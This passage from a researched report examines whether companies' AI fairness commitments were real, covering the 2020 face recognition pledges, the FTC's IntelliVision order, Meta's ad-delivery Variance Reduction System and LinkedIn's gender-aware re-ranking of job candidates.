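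The repair also had drawbacks for other people. To diversify its data, IBM built a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Software that recognises black protesters as reliably as white ones is fairer by most measures, but it also makes them easier for the police to track. By Bietti's stricter standard, the repair therefore didn't address the main question.

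### What the companies gave up in 2020

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limited their face recognition business within four days of one another, though no law required them to. The announcements brought them favourable coverage when companies were under pressure to take a position on racism.

IBM went furthest. In 2020 its chief executive told Congress that the company would no longer offer general-purpose face recognition or analysis software, and IBM shut down its online service. It probably lost little revenue, since CNBC reported at the time that the business did not bring in a significant amount. The words "general-purpose" also left room for custom work. In 2023 IBM won a £54.7 million contract for the British Home Office's biometrics platform, which helps police and immigration officers match photographs and fingerprints.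 IBM said the contract was consistent with its pledge because the platform was not for mass surveillance. That is a fair reading of the pledge, but probably not how most people understood it when it was made.

Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, and in May 2021 it extended the pause until further notice. Its best-known police customer, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had been paying about $7 a month. Amazon has never published its total revenue from the police, so the amount it gave up is unknown, but nothing suggests that it was large. The pause covers only face comparison in criminal investigations, so the police can still use Rekognition for other purposes. When the US Justice Department disclosed in January 2024 that the FBI had started a project with Rekognition, Amazon replied that nothing in the disclosure pointed to a breach of the pause.

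Microsoft promised not to sell face recognition to US police departments until a federal law regulated it. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had no such customers, so Microsoft gave up only possible future sales. Microsoft didn't mention federal agencies in the promise, and emails obtained by the American Civil Liberties Union showed that it had earlier pitched the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

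In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that infer a person's sex, age and emotions from a face, including the one that *Gender Shades* had tested. Customers were using these features, so retiring them was a clearer sacrifice than the pledge about the police. In 2024, with no federal law in place, Microsoft also barred US police departments from using its cloud version of OpenAI's models for face recognition.

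None of the three pledges cost its company enough to be a credible sign of commitment. They probably also had little effect on policing, since police forces could buy face recognition from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reports that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was already using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations. The pledges may still have had some influence on public debate by making face recognition look like a product that respectable companies avoid, but each company can lift its own limits at any time.

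### A claim of "zero bias"

IntelliVision, a Californian company that sold face recognition software to manufacturers, made a fairness commitment specific enough for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to check. The FTC's *Complaint*, announced in December 2024, compares the company's advertising with its evidence.

| What IntelliVision claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | It had no testing to support this |
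| Training on "millions of faces" | It had pictures of about 100,000 people and made altered copies of them |
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | On one of NIST's main measures, at least 100 algorithms did better |
| No photo or video can fool the software | Its tests were too weak to support this and did not compare demographic groups |

IntelliVision submitted its algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The results, which were public on NIST's website, indicated that its error rates differed by sex and by region of birth. The company nevertheless advertised its software as free of bias from late 2018 until early 2024. Independent testing is evidently not enough to prevent such claims if customers don't look up the results.

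IntelliVision's parent company used the software in home security systems and touch panels that people unlock by scanning their faces, so an error could give a stranger access or keep the owner out. The FTC didn't say how many sales the fairness claim had won, and fairness was one of several selling points, so it is unclear how much the company gained from the claim.

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if the seller didn't mean to deceive them. A seller also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC therefore only had to show that IntelliVision lacked an adequate basis for saying its software was unbiased, not that the software was biased.

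People disagree about what "bias" means, and Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, did not choose a definition. He did not accept that software is biased whenever its error rates differ between groups, since one might instead consider the developers' intentions, how careful they were, or whether the disparity reflects a real difference. But IntelliVision had used the word without explaining it, so he argued that the company had to be able to support every meaning a reasonable customer might give it. One such meaning is equal false positive and false negative rates across races and sexes, which IntelliVision's software did not have.

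Under Ferguson's reasoning, a company can choose its own measure of fairness only if it says which one it used. If its hiring program passes demographic parity, it may advertise exactly that. If it advertises "zero bias" instead, it has to be ready to defend that claim under equal opportunity and the other common measures too, some of which can rarely be met at the same time. Ferguson wrote only for himself, but he became the FTC's chairman in January 2025.

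The same standard does not cover vaguer promises. In comments to the FTC published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) writes that settled law covers express, falsifiable claims. That includes "Zero gender or racial bias" but not "AI systems should treat all people fairly." A careful lawyer would probably advise a company to publish the second kind of statement, so deception law can punish fairness-washing in product advertising but hardly applies to the AI principles that most large technology companies publish.

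### What the order requires

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids the company to misrepresent how its software performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. For 20 years, the company must have competent and reliable testing to support any claim of accuracy or lack of bias. It must also keep records of those tests, including any results that contradict its claims.

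The order did not fine IntelliVision or require it to change its software, although each future violation could cost the company up to $51,744. IntelliVision could comply by deleting a few sentences from its website and go on selling a product that works better for some groups than for others. That would stop misleading customers but would not help the people whom the software misidentifies. The FTC went further in an earlier case over harm to shoppers, when it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

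The FTC made the order final in January 2025 by a vote of five to none, and Digital Policy Alert's *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias in its AI facial recognition* lists it as in force. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a similar order, issued in 2024 against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. It said the complaint had been legally inadequate and the order unduly burdened innovation. According to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), this was the first result of a White House instruction to review all of the FTC's orders for such burdens. The IntelliVision order looks safer because Ferguson had voted for the case and the company was accused of making false claims about its own product, whereas Rytr was accused of offering a tool that other people might misuse.

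The FTC has continued to pursue exaggerated claims about AI, but its best-known cases concern what a product can do, not whether it treats races or sexes equally. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", and Workado overstated how well its software detects AI-written text. The case most similar to IntelliVision's may be accessiBe's. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tools could make websites meet accessibility guidelines. These guidelines protect disabled people, so the claim was at least partly about equal treatment.

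In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy that could make some real fairness work legally risky. Under it, a company may be deceiving customers if it steers its AI's outputs towards undisclosed ideological goals. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains that this could include replacing a correct result to avoid unequal outcomes for protected groups, even under pressure from a state law such as Colorado's. State Attorneys General (2026) replied that AI models are not naturally unbiased and that removing unlawful bias is "a Feature, not a Bug". Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumers.

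The proposal would not have hindered the repairs that followed *Gender Shades*, because those made the software more accurate. It would matter more for a hiring or lending model whose maker adjusts scores to bring groups' selection rates closer together. The maker might have to disclose the adjustment, so outsiders would at least know it had made one.

### How face recognition performs now

Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2018, but differences between groups remain. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, still compares how developers' submitted algorithms perform across age, sex and region of birth. It separates false negatives from false positives. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Poor photography often causes this error, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. A false positive, or false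 match, occurs when the software matches photographs of two different people.

False matches are harder to get rid of, because they occur even with excellent photographs. NIST attributes them mainly to the similarity of people's faces, and says that an algorithm may confuse members of one group more often if its training data included too few of them. Better training data might therefore solve the problem.

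False match rates can look too small to worry about. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* discusses an example in which the rate was 0.1% for black women and 0.025% for black men, which implies about 0.01% for white men. The association, which represents companies that sell the technology, stresses that all these rates are 0.1% or lower.

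That is reassuring when a phone compares its owner's face with a single stored picture. A police search may compare one face with thousands. If the false match rate is f and the software makes N independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>N</sup>

The table applies this formula to a search through photographs of 1,000 other people from the same group.

| | False match rate per comparison | Chance of at least one false match |
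|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.01% | 10% |
| Black men | 0.025% | 22% |
| Black women | 0.1% | 63% |

Real searches are more complicated, and NIST notes that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so the formula does not describe them. An officer should also check the software's suggestions before acting on them. But in January 2020, the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, for a theft he had not committed after a face recognition search wrongly matched him.

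Wider comparisons show larger gaps in error rates. Verihubs, a vendor of identity checks, cites an example from a 2022 NIST report in which the false match rate was one in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and roughly one in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over. This extreme pair doesn't show what a typical user would experience, but a company that advertised "zero bias" would still have to account for the gap.

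Algorithms also differ greatly from one another. NIST (2019) found that, when searching a database of faces, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, so a buyer need not choose between equity and accuracy. In facial analysis, where *Gender Shades* began, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps between groups are shrinking among the newest age-estimation programs.

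These results describe the algorithms that developers choose to submit, which are not always the ones their customers use. Patrick Grother, who co-wrote NIST's demographic reports, shows broad accuracy gains in results that run to 2026, but warns that users may keep using old algorithms. A developer can truthfully cite a good result for its latest version while a police force still searches with one it bought years ago.

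## Meta's advertising system: required fairness compared with voluntary fairness

The facial analysis companies repaired their software though no law required it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, promised fair delivery for housing, employment and credit ads, but a court order covered only housing. Meta said it would use the same system for all three, so researchers could run the same ad under each label and see whether the legal duty made a difference.

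### How an ad aimed at everyone can reach mostly one group

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a budget and a target audience, for example all adults within 25 miles of Chicago. Meta then decides which of those people see the ad. Each time a slot opens on someone's screen, its software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that person. The highest bid doesn't always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for what each ad is worth:

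total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta generally sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget, and does not tell the advertiser how much it bid for each person.

Suppose the bid for a housing ad is $10 and its quality score is worth $0.05. The software predicts that a typical woman will click 3% of the time and a typical man 2%. The ad is then worth $0.35 in an auction for a woman's attention and $0.25 in an auction for a man's. If the best rival ad is worth $0.30 in both, the housing ad wins every auction for women and loses every auction for men. In practice, rival ads differ between auctions, so the result is usually a skew rather than total exclusion. Rivals can also cause a skew, for instance if shops bid more for women than for men.

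Ads can reach groups unequally even when the advertiser isn't prejudiced. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad even when advertisers cannot select by sex, age or zip code. Showing people what they like seems fair for shampoo, but with housing, a guess about someone's interests can determine whether they ever hear about a flat.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

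The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint against Facebook in 2018 and charged it with discrimination in 2019. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the case, so the Justice Department took it over. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and announced a settlement the same day.

The Justice Department's case against Meta was its first against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids housing discrimination by race, sex, religion, disability and several other traits. The department alleged that Meta had let advertisers use such traits to choose who could see housing ads. It also objected to Special Ad Audience, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers and, according to the department, could take race and sex into account. Finally, it alleged that Meta's delivery system relied partly on protected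 traits when choosing who would see an ad. Meta denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations.

Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed, and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year. It also had to build a system to reduce disparities by sex and estimated race in the delivery of housing ads. An outside reviewer would check the results every four months, and a federal court would oversee the agreement until 27 June 2026.

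The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size. Meta had a stronger incentive to agree on numerical targets with the department, because otherwise the settlement would lapse and the department would take Meta to court. The two sides announced an agreement in January 2023.

The settlement required Meta to publish a statement on the importance of preventing discrimination, so some of its public commitment to fairness was a legal duty. The settlement didn't require Meta to use the new method for employment and credit ads, but its deputy general counsel, Roy Austin, said the company planned to do so even though HUD had raised concerns only about housing (Washington Times, 2022).

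### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta called its answer the Variance Reduction System (VRS). "Variance" here means the gap between the people who could have seen an ad and the people who did, not statistical variance. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), whose authors were all at Meta, explains the method.

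The system starts from the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. It weights these people by how many ads they saw, so someone who scrolls for hours counts for more than someone who visits once a week. If women received half of this audience's impressions (single showings of an ad), their eligible ratio is 50%.

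While an ad runs, the system counts how many of the ad's impressions go to each group. It takes users' sex from their profiles. Meta does not store users' race, so it estimates race from surname and zip code, using US census statistics. It also adds random noise to the counts to make it harder to work out any individual's race.

The variance is half the sum of the differences between the groups' eligible shares (e) and their shares of the ad's impressions (d):

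variance = ½ × (|e<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>| + |e<sub>2</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>| + …)

Suppose women and men each make up half of the eligible audience, but women receive 65% of an ad's impressions and men receive 35%. The variance is ½ × (15% + 15%) = 15%, above the settlement's main limit of 10%. If the ad had 1,000 impressions, moving 50 from women to men would meet the limit, and moving 150 would match the eligible audience exactly.

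Errors in estimating race can make the gap look smaller than it is. If the same figures applied to two racial groups and the method misclassified a fifth of each group as the other, the larger group's measured share would be 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59%. The measured variance would be 9%, so the ad would pass although its real variance is 15%.

The system closes a gap by multiplying the ad's bid by a factor before the auction, without changing the quality score. In the earlier example, the housing ad was worth $0.25 in an auction for a man, of which $0.20 came from the bid. A factor of 1.3 raises the bid portion to $0.26 and the ad's total value to $0.31, enough to beat the rival ad at $0.30.

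A trained model decides when to raise a bid. It receives a summary of the person's behaviour on Meta's platforms and a list of the groups the ad is currently reaching too little. One part of the model makes the decision for sex and another for race, and the bid is raised only if they agree. In one version the factor was large enough to lift an ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time. A second version also lowered bids for people in groups that the ad was reaching too much.

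The summary leaves out race and sex, but the model can close a gap between men and women only by learning which habits are more common in each group. To reverse the skew in delivery, it presumably uses much the same correlations that caused it.

In a two-week test on live ads, the version that raised and lowered bids reduced the share of housing ads above the 10% limit by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The version that only raised bids reduced it by 54% for sex and 30% for race. Timmaraju and colleagues note that their measure can count as demographic parity or as equal opportunity, depending on whether everyone the advertiser targeted is considered "qualified" to see the ad.

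### Meeting the targets

The settlement sets the share of housing ads that must stay within the limit, and the targets rose during the first year. The table gives the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, from the first and fifth reports by the reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse. The fifth report is *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Share of housing ads with | First target | First result, 2023 | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
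|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race of 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, though about one housing ad in seven still exceeded the 10% limit for race. In mid-2024, among ads with at least 300 impressions, 6.3% exceeded the limit for sex and 16.2% for race. If the system was still reducing these shares by 76% and 54%, as in the live test, they would have been roughly 27% and 35% without it.

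Meta proposed Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and paid it, so Guidehouse was not an independent auditor in the strict sense. It recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got exactly the same figures, which confirmed Meta's arithmetic. But Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and could not see the individual records behind the totals.

Guidehouse, the reviewer, did more than Imana and colleagues suggest when they say it "simply computes" the results from Meta's data. It also created artificial data to test how Meta samples users and estimates their race. It found that the results depended on how probable a racial estimate must be before Meta uses it, and judged Meta's 50% cut-off reasonable. Imana and colleagues write that Meta had not told the reviewer how much noise it adds to the counts, but Guidehouse states that Meta's agreement with the Justice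 Department defines the noise settings.

### An outside test with paired ads

Imana and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Southern California ran the first fully independent test of the system, without needing access to Meta's data. Advertisers must declare housing, employment and credit ads, and declaring an ad as housing switches the VRS on. The researchers ran each ad twice, once declared as housing and once undeclared, and compared the two audiences.

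An undeclared housing ad would have broken Meta's rules, so the researchers used ads for other things. They expected Meta to show an ad for a hair product mostly to black women and an ad for golf mostly to white men. The other four ads were for two universities, an insurance product and a financial product.

The researchers built their audiences from North Carolina's public voter register, which records race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with 7,500 each of black women, black men, white women and white men. Meta reports where an ad's viewers live but not their race, so the researchers took only black voters from some media regions and only white voters from others. They could then tell a viewer's race from the region.

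Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. The two copies went to separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Six ads, two traits (race and sex) and three repetitions made 36 pairs, which cost at most $1,440 in total.

The system worked for housing ads. In the race experiments, all 18 undeclared ads had a variance above 10%, while all 18 declared copies were below 10%, including 15 below 5%. The sex experiments were less informative because 15 of the 18 undeclared ads were already below 5%.

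These figures depend on an estimated baseline, since only Meta knows the true one. The researchers used the average delivery of the ads that ran with the VRS on, which was 42% to black users and 58% to white users. This method is somewhat circular, because it assumes that the system works and then measures how closely the ads match that average. But among the people on the researchers' lists whom Meta had matched to real accounts, 43% were black and 57% white, so the estimate is probably close.

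### Housing ads compared with employment and credit ads

Next, the researchers declared the hair product ad as an employment ad and as a credit ad, again with three audiences each. The last column of the table shows the difference between the share of black users and the 42% baseline. With only two groups, this difference equals the variance.

| How the researchers declared the ad | Share shown to black users | Variance |
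|---|---|---|
| Housing (VRS required) | 43–44% | 1–2% |
| Employment or credit (VRS voluntary) | 55–60% | 13–18% |
| Undeclared (no VRS) | 60–65% | 18–23% |

The system removed nearly all of the skew where the law required it. In the areas where Meta had extended it voluntarily, the skew stayed above the 10% limit for every ad, and delivery was closer to that of an ad with no correction. The voluntary version may still have had some effect, since its range of skew is just below that of the undeclared ads.

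Imana and colleagues call the extension "commendable" but conclude that it does not perform as people would expect from the housing results. They add that self-regulation is rarely enough. They also rely on earlier studies for this broader claim, since their own comparison covers one company and one ad.

Meta does not appear to have responded publicly to the study. The results could have several explanations other than neglect, and the test's design rules out some of them better than others.

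Different advertising markets are an unlikely cause. The ad was the same each time, whereas real job ads and real housing ads might attract different people and face different competition. Each ad also competes with all the others aimed at the same person, whatever their category. Competition could still have varied between audiences or over time.

The sample has only three ads per category, but luck alone does not convincingly explain the result. If the label made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 84 chance of the three housing ads having the three lowest shares of the nine. The more serious problem is that all nine ads were for the same hair product in the same state, and the comparison covered race but not sex. Meta's software might also treat a real job ad differently from a hair product ad labelled as a job.

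Meta may have given the voluntary version looser targets. The settlement's limits apply only to housing ads, and Meta has not published any for employment or credit ads. That would explain the result but hardly excuse it, because a company that may set its own target in private can choose one that requires almost no change. Alternatively, Meta may have been trying and not yet succeeded. Timmaraju and colleagues described a system built around housing ads, and wrote in 2023 that they were still working towards using it for employment and credit.

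Even if the voluntary version does very little, Meta may have kept its word. In January 2023, Meta said the system's goal was to help ensure that the audience for "a housing, employment, or credit ad more closely reflects" the eligible audience. A fall from about 62% to about 58% would fit that description. Readers could not have known that "more closely" might mean a near-perfect match for housing and a small improvement for jobs.

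The housing result is a real change made under legal pressure. The employment and credit result looks more like fairness-washing, because Meta announced one method for all three categories and seems to have delivered it properly only for housing. It is less clear what Meta gained from the wider promise, though it received some favourable publicity and perhaps less attention from the agencies that police hiring and lending. The evidence that the employment and credit systems stayed much the same comes from six ads at $20 each, which is enough to justify asking Meta for its figures but not enough to establish fairness-washing.

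The comparison also cannot show which part of the legal duty mattered. Housing ads had published targets, a reviewer and a judge, while employment and credit ads had none of these. Published targets alone might have been enough, and Imana and colleagues suggest them as the remedy for the voluntary categories. The lawsuit led Meta to build the system, so the voluntary version might never have existed without it.

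### Who paid for the change

The VRS made housing ads fairer by the settlement's measure, but also more expensive. Across the 36 pairs, turning it on reduced the number of different people who saw an ad by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. Meta passed these effects on to advertisers, who reached fewer people for the same budget, and to the users who no longer saw the ad.

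A gap between two groups can close because the neglected group sees more of an ad or because the favoured group sees less. Philosophers and lawyers call the second outcome levelling down when it leaves nobody better off. In four of the six experiments with the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it once the system was on. The researchers later corrected an error in their figures for men, but the correction did not change their conclusions.

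They also tried a simpler method, dividing a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for black women, black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, every group saw more of the ad than under the VRS, at a lower cost per person. The extra expense therefore comes from how Meta built its system, and fairness does not require it.

Budget-splitting doesn't guarantee equal numbers of impressions, and most advertisers don't know the race of their audience. The settlement also bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target people by race, so Meta would have to divide the budget itself. It would then be sorting individual users by estimated race, which it designed the VRS to avoid.

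### What the targets leave out

The settlement calculates variance from the number of impressions rather than the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad for a flat that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If half the eligible audience is women, the ad's variance is zero, even though it reached 100 times as many men as women.

It also counts every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore leave its largest ads uncorrected and still meet the targets. To see how much this might matter, the researchers looked at nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes figures for those. The largest 19% of the ads, the share allowed to exceed the 10% limit for race, accounted for 79% of all impressions.

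Nobody has shown that Meta did this. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, because ads with more than 1,000 impressions met the limits more often than the wider group that included smaller ads. But the figures don't show results for the very largest campaigns separately. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large advertisers, which would remove the doubt.

Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the civil rights group Upturn, adds that the system corrects only for race and sex. It leaves out disability and national origin, which the Fair Housing Act also protects, and combinations such as Black women. Ebadolahi bases the explainer on Imana and colleagues' study and commented on a draft of that study, so her criticism isn't a second independent finding.

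### After the oversight was due to end

The public record of the reviews ends well before the settlement expires. As of December 2025, the Justice Department's web page on the case listed five reports by Guidehouse, the last covering May to August 2024. On the usual schedule, three more should have been ready by then. The department's New York prosecutors had not changed their page of case news, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, since 24 January 2025, four days after the change of administration in Washington. The settlement required the reviewer to report to the department and Meta, not to the public, so the reviews may have continued without public reports.

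The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said whether Meta still uses the VRS. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but the numerical targets were part of the settlement and were due to expire with it.

Meta has kept its restrictions on advertisers. According to Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, anyone advertising housing, jobs or financial products in the United States still can't select an audience by sex, narrow it by age or target an area with a radius of less than 15 miles. Meta widened the credit category in January 2025 to cover financial products and services in general. ConductAtlas (2026), which logs changes to companies' policies, shows that the special categories were still in place on 30 August, two months after the oversight was due to end.

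These rules limit what advertisers may choose, and an advertiser can easily check that they are in force, because Meta's software rejects ads that break them. They don't affect how Meta picks viewers from the permitted audience, which the VRS was built to correct. Meta could switch off the VRS, or loosen it to whatever standard it uses for employment and credit, without any advertiser noticing. Doing so would save advertisers money, and Meta ended several of its diversity programmes in 2025, but neither fact shows that it has switched off or loosened the VRS.

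Imana, Shen and colleagues provide the data behind their comparisons in *Research Outputs from External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts*. Outsiders could repeat the hair product test for housing, which would take six ads and $120. No such test from after June 2026 seems to have been published.

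## LinkedIn's fair ranking of job candidates

LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, is the strongest case of a company making its AI fairer by choice. It found the problem itself, and no reported lawsuit or outside test prompted the repair. The facial analysis companies, by contrast, acted after outsiders embarrassed them, and Meta acted under a settlement. LinkedIn also tested its repair in a randomised experiment, which is better evidence of a real change than most companies offer.

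The product is LinkedIn Recruiter, which employers pay to use. A recruiter enters a job title, skills and a location, and the software returns a ranked list of members, 25 to a page. Recruiters start at the top and may never reach the later pages, so a candidate's position strongly affects whether recruiters see them.

The software did not use members' names, ages, genders or races, yet it favoured men. MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021) reports an explanation from John Jersin, a former vice president of product management at LinkedIn. The algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. Men are more likely than women to apply for jobs beyond their qualifications, list skills they have barely mastered, and pursue recruiters. The software detected these patterns and recommended men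 more often.

LinkedIn decided that the top results should reflect the mix of qualified candidates. Recruiter's *LinkedIn launches new tools and upgrades products* (2018), a trade magazine report, gives an example. If 6,500 engineers match a search and 40% of them are women, women should make up 40% of each page of results.

### How the re-ranking works

In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe the method they developed at LinkedIn. It does not change the scoring model, but reorders the model's ranked list of candidates in three steps.

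1. *Set the target share.* The software counts the women and men among everyone who matches the search. A group's share of these people is its target share, p.
2. *Set the limits at each place.* Among the first k candidates, a group must have at least p × k members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up.
3. *Choose the next candidate.* If a group is about to fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining member gets the place. Otherwise the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

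Suppose a list has ten places and the target for women is 40%. At least two of the first five candidates must then be women, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. The scores in the table are invented.

| Place | Women required so far | Ranked by score alone | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man, 95 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 93 | Man, 93 |
| 3 | 1 | Man, 91 | Woman, 88 |
| 4 | 1 | Man, 89 | Man, 91 |
| 5 | 2 | Woman, 88 | Woman, 80 |
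| 6 | 2 | Man, 87 | Man, 89 |
| 7 | 2 | Man, 85 | Man, 87 |
| 8 | 3 | Man, 83 | Woman, 78 |
| 9 | 3 | Man, 81 | Man, 85 |
| 10 | 4 | Woman, 80 | Woman, 76 |

The first two places go to the highest-scoring candidates because the rule does not yet require a woman. At the third place, 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which rounds down to one, so the highest-scoring woman moves up from fifth. By the end, two women with scores of 78 and 76 have replaced two men with scores of 83 and 81. Women and men are each still ranked by score within their own group.

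This meets equal opportunity if everyone who matches the search counts as qualified. In the engineer example, a balanced top 100 would contain 40 of the 2,600 women and 60 of the 3,900 men, about 1.5% of each. But matching a search is a rough test of being qualified. If women leave more of their skills off their profiles than men do, fewer of them will match, and the target for women will be too low.

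### The live test

Geyik and colleagues ran the test for three weeks in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users of LinkedIn Recruiter. A random half saw re-ranked lists, and the other half saw lists ranked by score alone.

| | Ranked by score alone | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the worse-off gender, first 100 places | −0.259 | −0.011 |
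| Messages that recruiters sent | baseline | within 1% |
| Messages that candidates answered favourably | baseline | within 1% |

A search counted as representative only if both genders met their minimum at every place on the list. This standard is demanding, so some lists that failed it may have been only slightly unbalanced.

Skew measures the size of the imbalance:

skew = log (group's share of the first k places ÷ group's target share)

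The skew is zero when a group has its target share and negative when it has less. Geyik and colleagues define it with natural logarithms, so −0.259 means that the worse-off gender had roughly 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means 99%. However, their worked example gives a skew of −0.3 for a group with half its target share, which is correct only for base-ten logarithms. If they also used base ten in the test, the worse-off gender went from about 55% of its target share to 97%. The improvement is large either way, but the uncertainty makes it harder to compare with later measurements.

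### What a free repair shows

The differences in messages were far from statistically significant, and LinkedIn extended the re-ranking to all users of LinkedIn Recruiter worldwide. In a large pool, a man ranked tenth and a woman ranked fourteenth are probably about equally suitable, so recruiters lose little if the two are swapped. The result weakens the excuse that making a product fairer must make it worse.

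The repair is much weaker evidence of how committed LinkedIn was. Geyik and colleagues mention a "keen interest" among customers in finding diverse talent, and the recruiting news site ERE described diversity as a priority for LinkedIn and many of its customers. LinkedIn announced the feature at its annual conference for recruiters. A company that cared only about sales would have had good reason to do the same. Geyik and colleagues also write that LinkedIn launched the feature worldwide on the basis of the test results, which included the business measures. We don't know whether LinkedIn would still have launched it, weakened the rule or dropped the idea if messages had fallen by 5%.

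Still, not all of LinkedIn's competitors did the same. Monster told MIT Technology Review that it also used data on members' behaviour but didn't correct for bias as LinkedIn did. Instead, it tried to attract users from diverse backgrounds and relied on employers to report whether the candidates it sent were representative. ZipRecruiter said that it left out names and classified people by 64 other types of information, though leaving out names had not been enough at LinkedIn. If re-ranking had obviously been profitable, we might expect more competitors to have copied it within three years. This is some evidence that people at LinkedIn cared about the result, although competitors' software may have had different faults.

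*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes LinkedIn's next published repair, to People Also Viewed, a feature that suggests profiles to look at. Women's profiles led to more new connections than those of men with the same score, so the software was underrating women. The team first tried repairs that did not use gender, but the best of these closed only 2.6 points of a 13.3-point gap. Adjusting the scores by gender closed the whole gap in offline tests. In a live test, the adjustment reduced the gap and raised clicks and other actions on profiles by 2%.

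The team also checked whether greater visibility exposed women to more unwanted contact. Women accepted 23% of connection requests, up from 20%, and reported slightly fewer requests, though they replied to slightly fewer messages.

Two repairs that didn't hurt the product don't prove that fairness repairs are usually harmless to products, because engineers have little reason to publish a repair that their employer rejected for doing too much harm. One rule in LinkedIn's framework could hurt the product, because it requires engineers to remove any information from a model if they can't justify using it, even if the model then performs worse. The team found no such information in People Also Viewed, so the case did not test the rule.

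### Limits of the repair

LinkedIn designed the measure, ran the test and reported the result. It also inferred members' gender and used those inferences to rearrange the lists. It probably also used them to check the lists, in which case a mistake about someone's gender would not have shown up in the results.

The version that LinkedIn launched covers only gender. Geyik and colleagues prove that its selection rule always works with up to three groups, but it can fail with four, because two groups may need the same place in the ranking. Combining two genders with two racial categories already makes four groups. The researchers had another method that works for any number of groups, but LinkedIn chose the simpler one, which also kept more of the highest-scoring candidates near the top.

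A representative list doesn't ensure fair hiring either. A recruiter can see ten women and fifteen men on a page and message only the men. Geyik and colleagues report the total number of messages but not how many went to women, so the test doesn't show whether women heard from more employers or whether more of them got jobs.

### A different standard in 2023

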